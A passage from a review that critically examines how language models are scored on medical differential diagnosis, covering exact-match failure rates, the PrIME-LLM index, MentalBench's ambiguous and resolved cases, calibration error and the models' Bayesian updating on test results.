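*z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart, and is zero if it keeps both diseases equally often in both kinds. The criterion, *c*, measures the model's bias, and is positive if it leans towards short answers. The three models in the table are invented.

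| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Right number of diagnoses | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Y | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Z | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

X, Y and Z choose the right number of diagnoses equally often, but they need different corrections. X is too slow to drop alternatives and Y is too quick, and either could reach about 74 per cent by correcting that tendency alone. Z has no such tendency to correct, but it is worse than the other two at interpreting the evidence.

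Real models can also get almost the same score while making opposite errors. Dong and colleagues cite a test of when to call a software tool, on which gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. In the researchers' own test, models judged whether to use a household or industrial tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models, but two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, leaned in opposite directions. The researchers could also shift a model's leaning without significantly changing its sensitivity. This shows that the two can vary separately, though the same numbers may not hold for medicine.

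The criterion depends on the mix of cases in a benchmark, so its values on different benchmarks can't be compared. The paired cases in *MentalBench* are a good basis for comparing models on the same benchmark, and its published scores show two models leaning in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini got 9.0 per cent of the ambiguous cases and 77.7 per cent of the resolved ones exactly right, while Qwen 3 8B got 55.4 per cent and 2.5 per cent.

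These percentages can't go straight into the formulas, because an answer can have the right number of diagnoses and still name the wrong disease. They do allow a rough check. A model that always picked the right diseases but decided at random whether to name one or two would have percentages that add up to 100. None of the 22 models reaches 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest with 95.0. The models may barely distinguish ambiguous from resolved cases, or they may distinguish them but lose the advantage by naming wrong diseases. The number of diagnoses in each answer would help to show which explanation is right.

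MentalBench's overall score also favours naming a single diagnosis, since only about a quarter of its cases have two correct ones. A model that always named one correct diagnosis would fail every ambiguous case and still score 73.6 per cent overall, higher than the 62.7 per cent scored by the best model tested.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

Exact match is a sensible main score for a benchmark with short, complete reference lists, provided that researchers report ambiguous and resolved cases separately and also publish hit and false-alarm rates. With longer reference lists, as in DDXPlus, hardly any answer will match exactly, so F1 is more informative.

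Cases from real patients usually have a final diagnosis but no agreed list. The Brier or logarithmic score is better for these cases, because it rewards a model for giving major depressive disorder its 44 per cent probability, and nobody has to decide where the list should end. If a system can output only names, discounted credit can serve a similar purpose, but its users must first say how much a second name is worth to them. Top-5 accuracy is adequate for a search tool that always shows five suggestions. Credit based on the ICD is more useful for describing a model's errors than for ranking models on differential diagnosis.

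Any of these scores needs two separate counts alongside it, one of the dangerous diseases that a model missed and one of the dangerous diseases that it listed after the evidence had ruled them out.

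## Do language models settle too early, or keep too many diagnoses?

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that language models settle too early. Their study, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, which Mass General Brigham announced that year, tested 21 models and found that they often failed more than 80 per cent of the questions about differential diagnosis. The researchers concluded that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, while clinicians preserve uncertainty and refine the list as they learn more.

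*MentalBench*'s results are more mixed. On its psychiatric cases, some models usually named one disease when two were possible, and others usually named two when the evidence had ruled one out. Both studies gave no partial credit, and their headline figures depend a good deal on that choice.

### Twenty-nine staged cases

Rao and colleagues took their cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference that publishes teaching cases online. The model first read the patient's history, symptoms and examination findings, and was asked which of several diseases remained possible. Later questions covered which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The model received test results along the way, even if it had failed the differential question. The questions were "select all that apply", so the model had to decide yes or no on every option.

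Each model answered 258 questions three times. Rao and colleagues ran the models without web search or optional reasoning settings, so some probably performed below their best. One medical student checked each free-text answer against the manual's key. The study ran from January to December 2025. The newest models were Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0, and the oldest, such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash, date from 2024.

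No clinicians answered the questions, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with people. Their remark that clinicians preserve uncertainty may be true, but the study didn't test it.

### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues wanted a single number that rewards a model for doing evenly well at every stage of a case. Their Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs, or PrIME-LLM, uses five axes that spread out from a common centre, one each for differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions. They mark the model's accuracy on each axis and join the marks. The score is the area of the resulting shape divided by the area for a perfect model. If $a_1$ to $a_5$ are the accuracies in order around the plot, this works out as

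$$\text{PrIME-LLM} = \frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

A model that is equally accurate on every axis gets a PrIME-LLM score equal to the square of its accuracy, so 0.9 on every axis scores 0.81. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and their PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, which is just as wide a spread as that of the scores, and the two measures ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98). This weakens Rao and colleagues' argument that the wider spread of PrIME-LLM scores is a sign that accuracy hides important differences.

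The score also barely penalises uneven accuracy across domains. Peter Attia MD's *clinical performance of ai models*, a commentary on the study, gives the example of a model that averages 85 per cent despite getting only 50 per cent in one domain. If its accuracy is equal in the other four, it scores 0.715, which is less than 0.01 below the 0.723 for a model with 85 per cent in every domain.

The order of the axes can matter more than that. A model with 50 per cent in two neighbouring domains and 100 per cent in the other three scores 0.65, slightly more than a balanced model with the same average. If the two weak domains are not neighbours, it scores 0.60. The models were weakest in differential diagnosis and testing, which are neighbours in the published order.

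For differential diagnosis, the accuracy on that one axis is more useful than the area. But the formula helps show what "accuracy" means in this study, and this matters for the headline.

### How a mostly right answer becomes a failure

Rao and colleagues define the failure rate as the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly, using the exact-match rule from the previous section. The paper reports failure rates "often exceeding 0.80" for differential diagnosis. Mass General Brigham and Peter Attia MD say that all 21 models exceeded 0.80.

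Exact match becomes very hard as the number of options grows. If a model judges each of *n* options correctly with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole question right with probability $q^n$.

| Accuracy on each option | 1 option | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 24% | 6% |
| 85% | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |

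A model that judges each option correctly 85 per cent of the time would therefore fail 80 per cent of the ten-option questions. Real errors are not independent, because a model that misreads the patient will probably get several options wrong at once. The errors are then concentrated in fewer questions, and full matches are more common than in the table. Even so, a model that fails 80 per cent of the questions may still get most of the options right.

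The PrIME-LLM scores confirm that the accuracy figures include partial credit. If accuracy also counted only full matches, a model that failed at least 80 per cent of the differential questions would have an accuracy of at most 0.2 on that axis. Even with perfect marks everywhere else, its score could not exceed (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2)/5, or 0.68, but Grok 4 scored 0.78.

Peter Attia MD puts accuracy on the differential questions at around 75 per cent. If that is the share of options judged correctly, and 20 per cent of answers were perfect, then the answers counted as failures still got about 69 per cent of their options right on average.

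Partial credit has the opposite fault of making weak answers look better than they are. If half the options are right, a model that selects nothing gets 50 per cent, so an accuracy of 75 per cent is only halfway between an empty answer and a perfect one. It is fair to say that these models usually made at least one mistake on the list but rarely got most of it wrong.

According to Peter Attia MD, the models were about 85 to 95 per cent accurate on final diagnosis and failed less than 40 per cent of the time. The gap between final and differential diagnosis is therefore perhaps 15 points in accuracy but more than 40 points in failure rate. The all-or-nothing rule is much harder on differential questions if final-diagnosis questions have one right option. A model that recognises the disease then gets every option right in one step, whereas on a differential question it may have to include each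 of five right options.

Even with partial credit, models were less accurate on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. In a regression that adjusted for the difficulty of individual questions, accuracy on differential diagnosis was 0.08 below the reference category, which by elimination is diagnostic testing. Accuracy on final diagnosis was 0.13 above it, a difference of 0.21 between the two. This weakness is substantial, but less alarming than a failure rate of 80 per cent suggests.

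An earlier study by the same group shows how much the scoring rule matters. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on all 36 of the manual's cases available at the time. They gave a point for each correct decision, and ChatGPT scored 60.3 per cent on differential diagnosis and 76.9 per cent on final diagnosis. By that measure, ChatGPT did not fail most of the time, but under the later rule GPT-3.5 would almost certainly have done worse than any of the 21 newer models.

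In the two regressions, ChatGPT in 2023 was 15.8 points less accurate on differential diagnosis than on miscellaneous questions, and the 21 later models were 16 points less accurate. Models had improved a great deal in the meantime, but apparently by about as much on general medical knowledge as on differentials. The comparison is rough, and the close match is partly luck, because the case sets and statistical methods differed slightly.

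Factors other than early commitment could also explain the gap. The differential questions come before the test results, so the models have less evidence. The manual's cases are also public and may have been in a model's training data. Memorisation would probably help most with the final diagnosis, since that is the part of a case that people discuss and repeat.

Rao and colleagues also found that some cases were hard for every family of models, which they interpret as a sign of broad limits in reasoning. But a long list of options or a debatable answer key would also make a case hard for every model. The differential questions ask which conditions "cannot be eliminated", and doctors can disagree about that even when they agree on a disease's probability. If the key marks every disease as either right or wrong, a sensible answer can fail because of one borderline disease. *A Proposed Rubric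 for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* instead recommends a key that lists acceptable alternatives and dangerous mimics separately.

### Do the failures come from settling early?

A failure rate cannot show whether a model named too few diseases or too many. The table compares four possible answers to a question with ten options, five of which are right. Its last column uses the rule from the blood-cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues, who count only the best *N* diagnoses on a model's list, where *N* is the length of the reference list. They deduct a point for each diagnosis beyond ten or twice *N*, whichever is larger.

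| Answer | Options judged correctly | Exact match | Braitsch and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right disease | 60% | Fail | 20% |
| Four of the five right diseases | 90% | Fail | 80% |
| All five, plus one wrong disease | 90% | Fail | 100% |
| All ten options | 50% | Fail | 100% |

The first answer is premature closure, and the last rules nothing out. Rao and colleagues count both as failures, along with the two good answers between them. A model that chose only one disease would get 60 per cent of the options right here, which is less than the 75 per cent that Peter Attia MD reports. But if only three of the ten options were right, the same approach would score 80 per cent. We can't tell from these scores whether the models settled too early or kept too many diagnoses without knowing how many right options they left out and how many wrong ones they added.

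Rao and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Peter Attia MD accepts it and adds that models may do well on final diagnosis because of the same tendency to jump to one answer. That is possible, but a model would also do well if it kept a broad list and narrowed it correctly when the test results arrived.

Other studies suggest that models name as many diseases as the request seems to call for. In *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* (2024), researchers gave GPT-3.5 the first part of each of 40 published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and asked for a differential diagnosis. It listed three to twelve diseases per case, about seven on average, and included the final diagnosis in 17 of the 40 cases. When the researchers then asked for the most likely diagnosis, GPT-3.5 chose the right one in 11 of those 17.

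These cases were hard and GPT-3.5 is an old model, so its low accuracy matters less now than the pattern in its answers. It did not settle on one diagnosis when asked for a list, but the length of the list "appeared random", so it still failed to match the number of diagnoses to the evidence.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), a study of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning, reports something similar for a much newer model. GPT-5.1 tended to list the correct diagnosis in its differential instead of naming it as the main one. The record had a separate space for the differential, which gave the model a natural place to put alternatives. The 2023 study also found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to give any diagnosis and sometimes recommended unnecessary tests, and a tendency to settle early explains neither.

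### Opposite errors on the same cases

*MentalBench* allows a more direct test, because its ambiguous cases have two right answers, its resolved cases have one, and the researchers report results for each type separately. They tested 22 models, the newest being GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. For both types, they asked each model to select one or more of four diagnoses and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. The table shows the percentage of cases that each of ten models got right.

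| Model | Ambiguous | Resolved | Average of the two | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 74.8 | 44.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5 | 70.3 | 46.4 | 62.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.9 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.0 | 77.7 | 43.4 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2 | 59.8 | 47.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.3 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8 | 35.0 | 37.4 | 47.1 |
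| Qwen 3 235B | 54.2 | 28.6 | 41.4 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.5 | 9.2 | 30.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55.4 | 2.5 | 29.0 | 33.1 |

The last column also includes the clear charts and patient narratives, where the instructions asked for a single answer. Most of the leading models got about 94 per cent of the charts and about 90 per cent of the narratives right. Models with more than 30 billion parameters scored an average of 3.7 points lower on the narratives than on the charts, while smaller ones scored 10.6 points lower. Missing and informal information is therefore a modest problem for a large model told to name one disease. Scores fall much further when two diseases share symptoms and the model has to decide how many to keep.

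The proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored on average 39.6 points lower on ambiguous cases than on resolved ones, a pattern of under-inclusion, or keeping too few diagnoses. The open models scored 22.7 points higher on the ambiguous cases, a pattern of over-inclusion, or keeping too many.

Openness probably isn't the cause. GPT-4o, the oldest proprietary model, had a gap of only 8 points, much closer to Llama 3.1 70B's than to GPT-5-mini's 69. MentaLLaMA 7B, an open model, leaned towards single answers. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since the smallest and largest of the four Qwen 2.5 models leaned most strongly towards naming two diseases. Differences in training seem more likely, but companies publish too little about their training for anyone to check.

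### Do the models notice that the evidence has changed?

The scoring section left open whether models barely distinguish ambiguous from resolved cases, or distinguish them but lose marks by naming the wrong diseases. The researchers published precision and recall for six models, and these are enough to estimate how many diagnoses each model named. Recall multiplied by the number of right answers gives the right diagnoses named per case, and dividing by precision gives all the diagnoses named:

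$$\text{diagnoses named per case} = \frac{\text{right answers per case} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ambiguous cases, this is 2 × 0.575/0.958, or about 1.2.

| Model | Precision, ambiguous | Recall, ambiguous | Named, ambiguous | Precision, resolved | Recall, resolved | Named, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
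| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.9 |

A model that followed the evidence would name 2.0 diagnoses on average in the ambiguous cases and 1.0 in the resolved ones. None of the six models comes close to that change, and the largest, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, is about 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always names one disease and Gemma 3 27B nearly always names two, in both kinds of case. These averages are approximate because the published F1 scores do not exactly match the precision and recall, but the discrepancies would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

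The models rarely left out the right disease in resolved cases. Gemma 3 27B included it in 96 per cent of them but gave it alone in only 9 per cent. In the other 87 per cent, it added at least one disease that the case was meant to rule out. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which most often settled too early on ambiguous cases, made most of its errors on resolved cases by keeping too many diseases. It added at least one that should have been ruled out in about 18 per cent of resolved cases, and left out the right disease in 7 per cent.

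In the resolved cases, models mostly confused closely related disorders. They mixed up major depressive disorder with adjustment disorder and with the bipolar disorders, and schizophrenia with schizoaffective disorder. They had particular trouble with persistent depressive disorder, which differs from major depressive disorder mainly in how long it lasts. In each of these pairs, a single fact about timing or severity distinguishes one disorder from the other.

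### What happens when the model knows there is one answer

The researchers then varied the instructions for the resolved cases. They asked the models for all diagnoses consistent with the patient's presentation, for one or more answers, or for the single best answer. All the models they tested did well when asked for the single best answer and much worse with the other two instructions.

In the resolved cases for each pair, the evidence points to each disease equally often, so a model that ignored this evidence and always chose the same disease would be right only about half the time. Models that do well when they must choose one disease are therefore using the evidence to rank the two, but they fail to use it to remove the lower-ranked one from the list.

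The researchers conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but can't decide how much to include in a diagnosis without outside guidance. That seems right, but telling a model that there is one answer goes beyond guidance, because it reveals half of what the resolved cases test and makes over-inclusion impossible. A doctor can't supply this hint, because a doctor who knew that only one disease remained would already have done much of the diagnostic work.

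The experiment also covered only the resolved cases. On the ambiguous cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.96, so the diseases it named were nearly always right, but precision doesn't measure whether it could have named the other correct disease. Telling the model that an ambiguous case has exactly two answers would test this.

### What the overall score hides

MentalBench's overall score favours naming a single disease, which helps Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the best overall score. Claude got 55 per cent of the ambiguous and resolved cases right. A model that ranked the diseases perfectly but always named only the first would get 67 per cent, because there are twice as many resolved cases as ambiguous ones.

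If the two types count equally, always naming one disease earns at most 50 per cent, and the order of the tested models changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 47.5 per cent, just ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls to 44.9. The differences at the top are small, and the benchmark has far fewer seeds than cases, so it would be unwise to read much into the new ranking. It matters more that the top model depends on how the two types are weighted. Nobody knows what share of patients in a psychiatric clinic have two plausible diagnoses after the first interview, so no weighting is better justified than the others.

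The overall accuracy that Rao and colleagues report has the same drawback, because it combines differential diagnosis with four other kinds of question. A model can reach 90 per cent overall while scoring much lower on differential diagnosis.

### Is naming one disease really an error?

A more serious objection to the ambiguous cases is the one raised earlier about the word "correct" in the instructions. A model that names only the likelier of two mutually exclusive diseases may have read the question sensibly, but MentalBench marks its answer wrong. The researchers also confusingly describe such answers as missing "valid comorbidities", although comorbidities are diseases that a patient has at the same time.

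The researchers told the language models writing the ambiguous cases that the patient "LACKS definitive criteria for either" disease, and that the text should make a definitive diagnosis impossible. Yet the answer key counts both diseases as correct. A strict reader of the DSM might say that neither diagnosis is established, but "neither" wasn't an option. The answer key makes sense only if "correct" means "still possible", and the researchers didn't say that in the main prompt.

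The prompt also forbade any explanation. A doctor could write "probably depression, but ask about past mania", which names one working diagnosis and keeps another open. A model could give only one or two letters, and either choice would lose part of that meaning. This restriction may also have hurt some models more than others. A model with hidden reasoning can still compare the diseases before it answers, while a model without it has to write the first letter and then immediately add a second or stop.

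These objections could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 names one disease when two are possible, but not why Gemma 3 27B names two when the evidence has ruled one out, because the second disease is then wrong in either sense of "correct". The models also kept too many diseases in the resolved cases when the researchers asked which diagnoses were "consistent with" the presentation, so clearer wording did not eliminate the error. The evidence that open models keep too many diagnoses is therefore stronger than the evidence that proprietary models settle too early.

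One set of figures may indicate how much the wording matters. A check on whether models favour cases written in their own prose gave scores of 35 to 37 per cent for GPT-5.1, 42 to 44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 to 60 for Qwen 3 235B. These look like results on ambiguous cases, the only type on which the three models rank in that order in the main results. But all three scores are higher than in the main results, where GPT-5.1 got 22.5 per cent. The higher scores could come from a prompt that asked for consistent diagnoses instead of correct ones. If so, rewording the question helped GPT-5.1 noticeably but still left it wrong on more than 60 per cent of the cases.

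Faulty cases, such as the one that lists post-traumatic stress disorder without a trauma, might also explain some of the poor results. But even if half the ambiguous cases had a fault like this and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all its points on the other half, it would have named both diseases in only 30 per cent of the sound cases. Faults in the resolved cases, such as the one that gives schizophrenia as the answer after two months of illness, could also justify some of the hedging on them. These faults would have to be extremely common to explain Gemma's 87 per cent.

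All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them. Handler and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but their tests did not show whether either would keep a second plausible disease on the list. *MentalBench* is public, so researchers could run its ambiguous and resolved cases on current models, ask which diagnoses remain possible, and publish how many each model names for each type of case.

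## Do models know how likely each diagnosis is?

When a model names only bipolar disorder in an ambiguous case, its answer doesn't show what probability it assigned to that diagnosis. It may have misjudged the evidence and assigned 99 per cent, or it may have judged the evidence well, assigned 56 per cent, and still left out a disease with a 44 per cent chance. Researchers need the model's probabilities to tell which happened.

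### Asking, reading and counting

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask for one. This works with any model, but the model generates a figure like "60%" as text, like the rest of its answer, and the figure need not match what the model does elsewhere.

Researchers with access to a model's internal scores can read its token probabilities instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If a question offers "A. Yes" and "B. No", they can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B". When the candidates are named diseases, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) combines the probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate's label and scales the results so they add up to 1.

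They can also put the same question to the model 100 times and count how often it gives each diagnosis.

These methods measure different things. If a model has correctly learned that 56 of every 100 patients like the woman from the clinic have bipolar disorder, it should write 56 per cent when asked for a number. When asked for the most likely diagnosis, it should write "bipolar disorder" every time. The token probability and the count measure how likely the model is to give that answer, so both should be close to 100 per cent even though the diagnosis is uncertain.

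Token probabilities can also be too low. A model that is certain of the diagnosis may still divide its probability between "bipolar disorder", "bipolar II disorder" and "manic depression", so researchers have to group answers with the same meaning. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* adds that token probabilities often track real uncertainty after a model's initial training on text, but later training to please human raters distorts them. It also cites experiments in which researchers told models that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The models could repeat the figure, but their token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" did not match it.

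Asking models for words instead of numbers introduces a different distortion. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to verbal expressions of likelihood, both positive and negative. When a model calls a diagnosis "unlikely", a doctor may therefore take the word to mean a lower probability than the model assigns to it.

### Calibration error

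Expected calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the share of its diagnoses that turn out to be right. Researchers group diagnoses with similar stated probabilities, find the gap between the average stated probability and the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{\text{diagnoses in group}}{\text{all diagnoses}} \times \big|\,\text{share right} - \text{average stated probability}\,\big|$$

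Here are ten invented diagnoses, each the model's leading diagnosis for a different patient.

| Stated probability | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.18. Nearly all of it comes from the four diagnoses at 90 per cent, where the model was overconfident. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, since even a well-calibrated model would get at least two of four such diagnoses wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

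A model can have a low calibration error and still give probabilities that are not useful. Six of the ten diagnoses were right, so a model that stated 60 per cent every time would have a calibration error of zero, but a doctor could not use its figures to decide which diagnoses to check. The Brier score would penalise the model for failing to separate likely diagnoses from unlikely ones.

Many studies calculate calibration error from the leading diagnosis alone, so they miss errors in the probabilities a model gives the other diagnoses. Suppose a model correctly gives bipolar disorder 56 per cent. Its calibration error would be the same whether it put the other 44 per cent on major depressive disorder or on a thyroid disease that the evidence excludes.

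### One third for every patient

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, give a real example of good calibration without useful probabilities. They used the records of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43 per cent had sepsis, 16 per cent an abnormal heart rhythm and 11 per cent heart failure. They turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. They got probabilities for each disease in two ways, by asking the model for a percentage and by reading its token probabilities for "Yes" and "No". For comparison, they trained a conventional statistical classifier on the same data.

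Neither token probabilities nor stated percentages did better than chance at distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it. In randomly chosen pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, the patient with the disease got the higher figure an average of 49.9 per cent of the time with token probabilities and 50.9 per cent with stated percentages. Chance would give 50 per cent. The token probabilities for all patients fell between 0.323 and 0.337.

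But the calibration error of Mistral's token probabilities was only 0.07 for sepsis, slightly better than the trained classifier's 0.09. It was 0.18 for abnormal heart rhythm and 0.21 for heart failure. Giving every patient a probability of one third would produce similar errors of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22 respectively, which are the differences between one third and each disease's true rate. The errors grow as the diseases get rarer because the model's answer stays the same.

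The percentages that models stated had larger errors, up to 0.77 for Llama on heart failure. That error fell to 0.01 when Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the description. Knowing the patient's sex can't account for such a large improvement, so the change mainly shows how unstable Llama's percentages were.

The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. The classifier had been trained on hundreds of labelled patients from the same hospital, while the language models were given no examples and had only measurements, without symptoms or history. Both language models are also old. Even so, the study shows why a calibration error should always be reported with a measure of how well the probabilities separate sick patients from healthy ones.

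### Before and after a test

Researchers can check a model's probabilities directly when medical studies have established how common a disease is and how accurate its test is. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*. They used five short cases from an earlier survey of 553 US clinicians, who had estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The researchers gave GPT-4 each case 100 times.

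In all five cases, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' both before the test and after a negative result. After a positive result, GPT-4 was more accurate than the clinicians in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

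The published medians can also be used to calculate the likelihood ratio that each group implicitly used, which neither paper does. This ratio is the odds after a positive test divided by the odds before it. The table shows the median probabilities, in per cent, with this implied ratio in brackets. The reference ratios pair the low ends and the high ends of the published ranges.

| Case | Reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
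|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 → 46–65 (2.6) | 80 → 95 (4.8) | 72 → 95 (7.4) | 70 → 95 (8.0) |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 → 3–9 (15–33) | 5 → 50 (19) | 1.4 → 7.8 (6.0) | 0.3 → 2.8 (9.6) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4.4 → 2–11 (2.0–2.7) | 10 → 70 (21) | 2.5 → 69 (86) | 5 → 11 (2.3) |
| Urinary infection | 0–1 → 0–8.3 (about 9) | 20 → 80 (16) | 26 → 90 (26) | 15 → 90 (51) |

Ratios calculated from medians are rough, but many of these are too far from the reference for that to explain the difference. Both models gave a positive test too much weight for pneumonia and urinary infection, and too little for breast cancer. GPT-4 treated a positive heart test as more than 30 times as informative as it is, while o1-preview gave it the right weight.

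The breast cancer case shows that a model can reach a good answer through errors that cancel out. GPT-4's final estimate of 7.8 per cent is within the reference range, but its starting estimate was about five times too high and it then updated too little on the mammogram. The clinicians gave the mammogram about the right weight but still ended at 50 per cent, because their starting estimate of 5 per cent was too high.

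The pattern was similar after a negative test for pneumonia. GPT-4's estimate fell from 72 to 25 per cent and the clinicians' from 80 to 50, against a reference range of 10 to 19. GPT-4 ended closer to that range, but a correct update from 72 per cent would have left it at about 46, and the clinicians' update was closer to the right size. GPT-4's smaller error after negative results is therefore weak evidence that it updates well.

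In the urinary case, the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms, so there was no infection to treat, although the question was worded as if there were. Rodman and colleagues note that some clinicians recognised this, but GPT-4's answers did not reflect it. After a positive test, the middle half of GPT-4's 100 estimates fell between 90 and 95 per cent, while the middle half of the clinicians' ranged from 30 to 95. Because GPT-4's estimates varied so little, asking it repeatedly would have made a badly wrong answer look very reliable.

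Both models are old, the cases are few and simple, and the clinicians' survey was already public when OpenAI trained o1-preview. Among later studies, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' theorem when updating on information in a prompt, but improve drastically when they can reason at length and run code. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments from outside medicine and found that 99 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 per cent of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. A doctor who reasoned this way would permanently rule out a diagnosis after one finding.

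Extra evidence can even make a model's probabilities less accurate. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested six models on judging how urgently patients needed care, and found that the models assigned a lower probability to the correct urgency level as they read more of the conversation.

### Do models forget how common a disease is?

Base-rate neglect, described in the first section, means giving too little weight to how common a disease is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that physicians asked how likely breast cancer is after a positive mammogram often give the test's sensitivity instead. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which 79 per cent of 160 gynaecologists failed a similar problem.

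The fifth case in the clinicians' survey only required a calculation, and the correct answer was 2 per cent. The clinicians' median answer was 95 per cent and GPT-4's was 2 per cent, so GPT-4 could use a base rate when the question supplied the numbers. It did much worse when it had to estimate the starting probability itself. For pneumonia, it started at 72 per cent, when the correct range was 25 to 42 per cent. Even a correct update from 72 per cent would have given 87 per cent after a positive test, so most of its final error came from the starting estimate.

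Models' calculations are not completely reliable either. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that the models got nearly all its multiple-choice questions right, but their errors were concentrated in questions that need Bayesian reasoning or involve changing scientific knowledge.

*MoBayes* (2026) suggests that models may have the opposite fault of favouring common diseases too much. The paper divided the 49 diseases in DDXPlus into common, medium and rare, and found that a language model alone was much less accurate on the rare ones. A system that calculated the probabilities with a separate Bayesian program was about equally accurate on all three groups. The paper attributes the language model's gap to its training text, in which some diseases appear far more often than others.

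That may be the cause, but the drop in accuracy doesn't prove it. If a common disease and a rare one explain the symptoms equally well, a good diagnostician will name the common one and miss some rare cases. To show that a model overrates common diseases, researchers would have to compare its probabilities with how often similar patients have each disease.

### How well does the case support the diagnosis?

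Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, published in *JMIR Formative Research*, tried to use token probabilities to measure how strongly the facts of a case support a diagnosis. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a patient's description followed by "The final diagnosis is", and calculated how predictable each possible diagnosis was as the next piece of text. If a diagnosis *d* has *N* tokens, and *c* is the case description, then

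$$\text{perplexity}(d \mid c) = P(d \mid c)^{-1/N}$$

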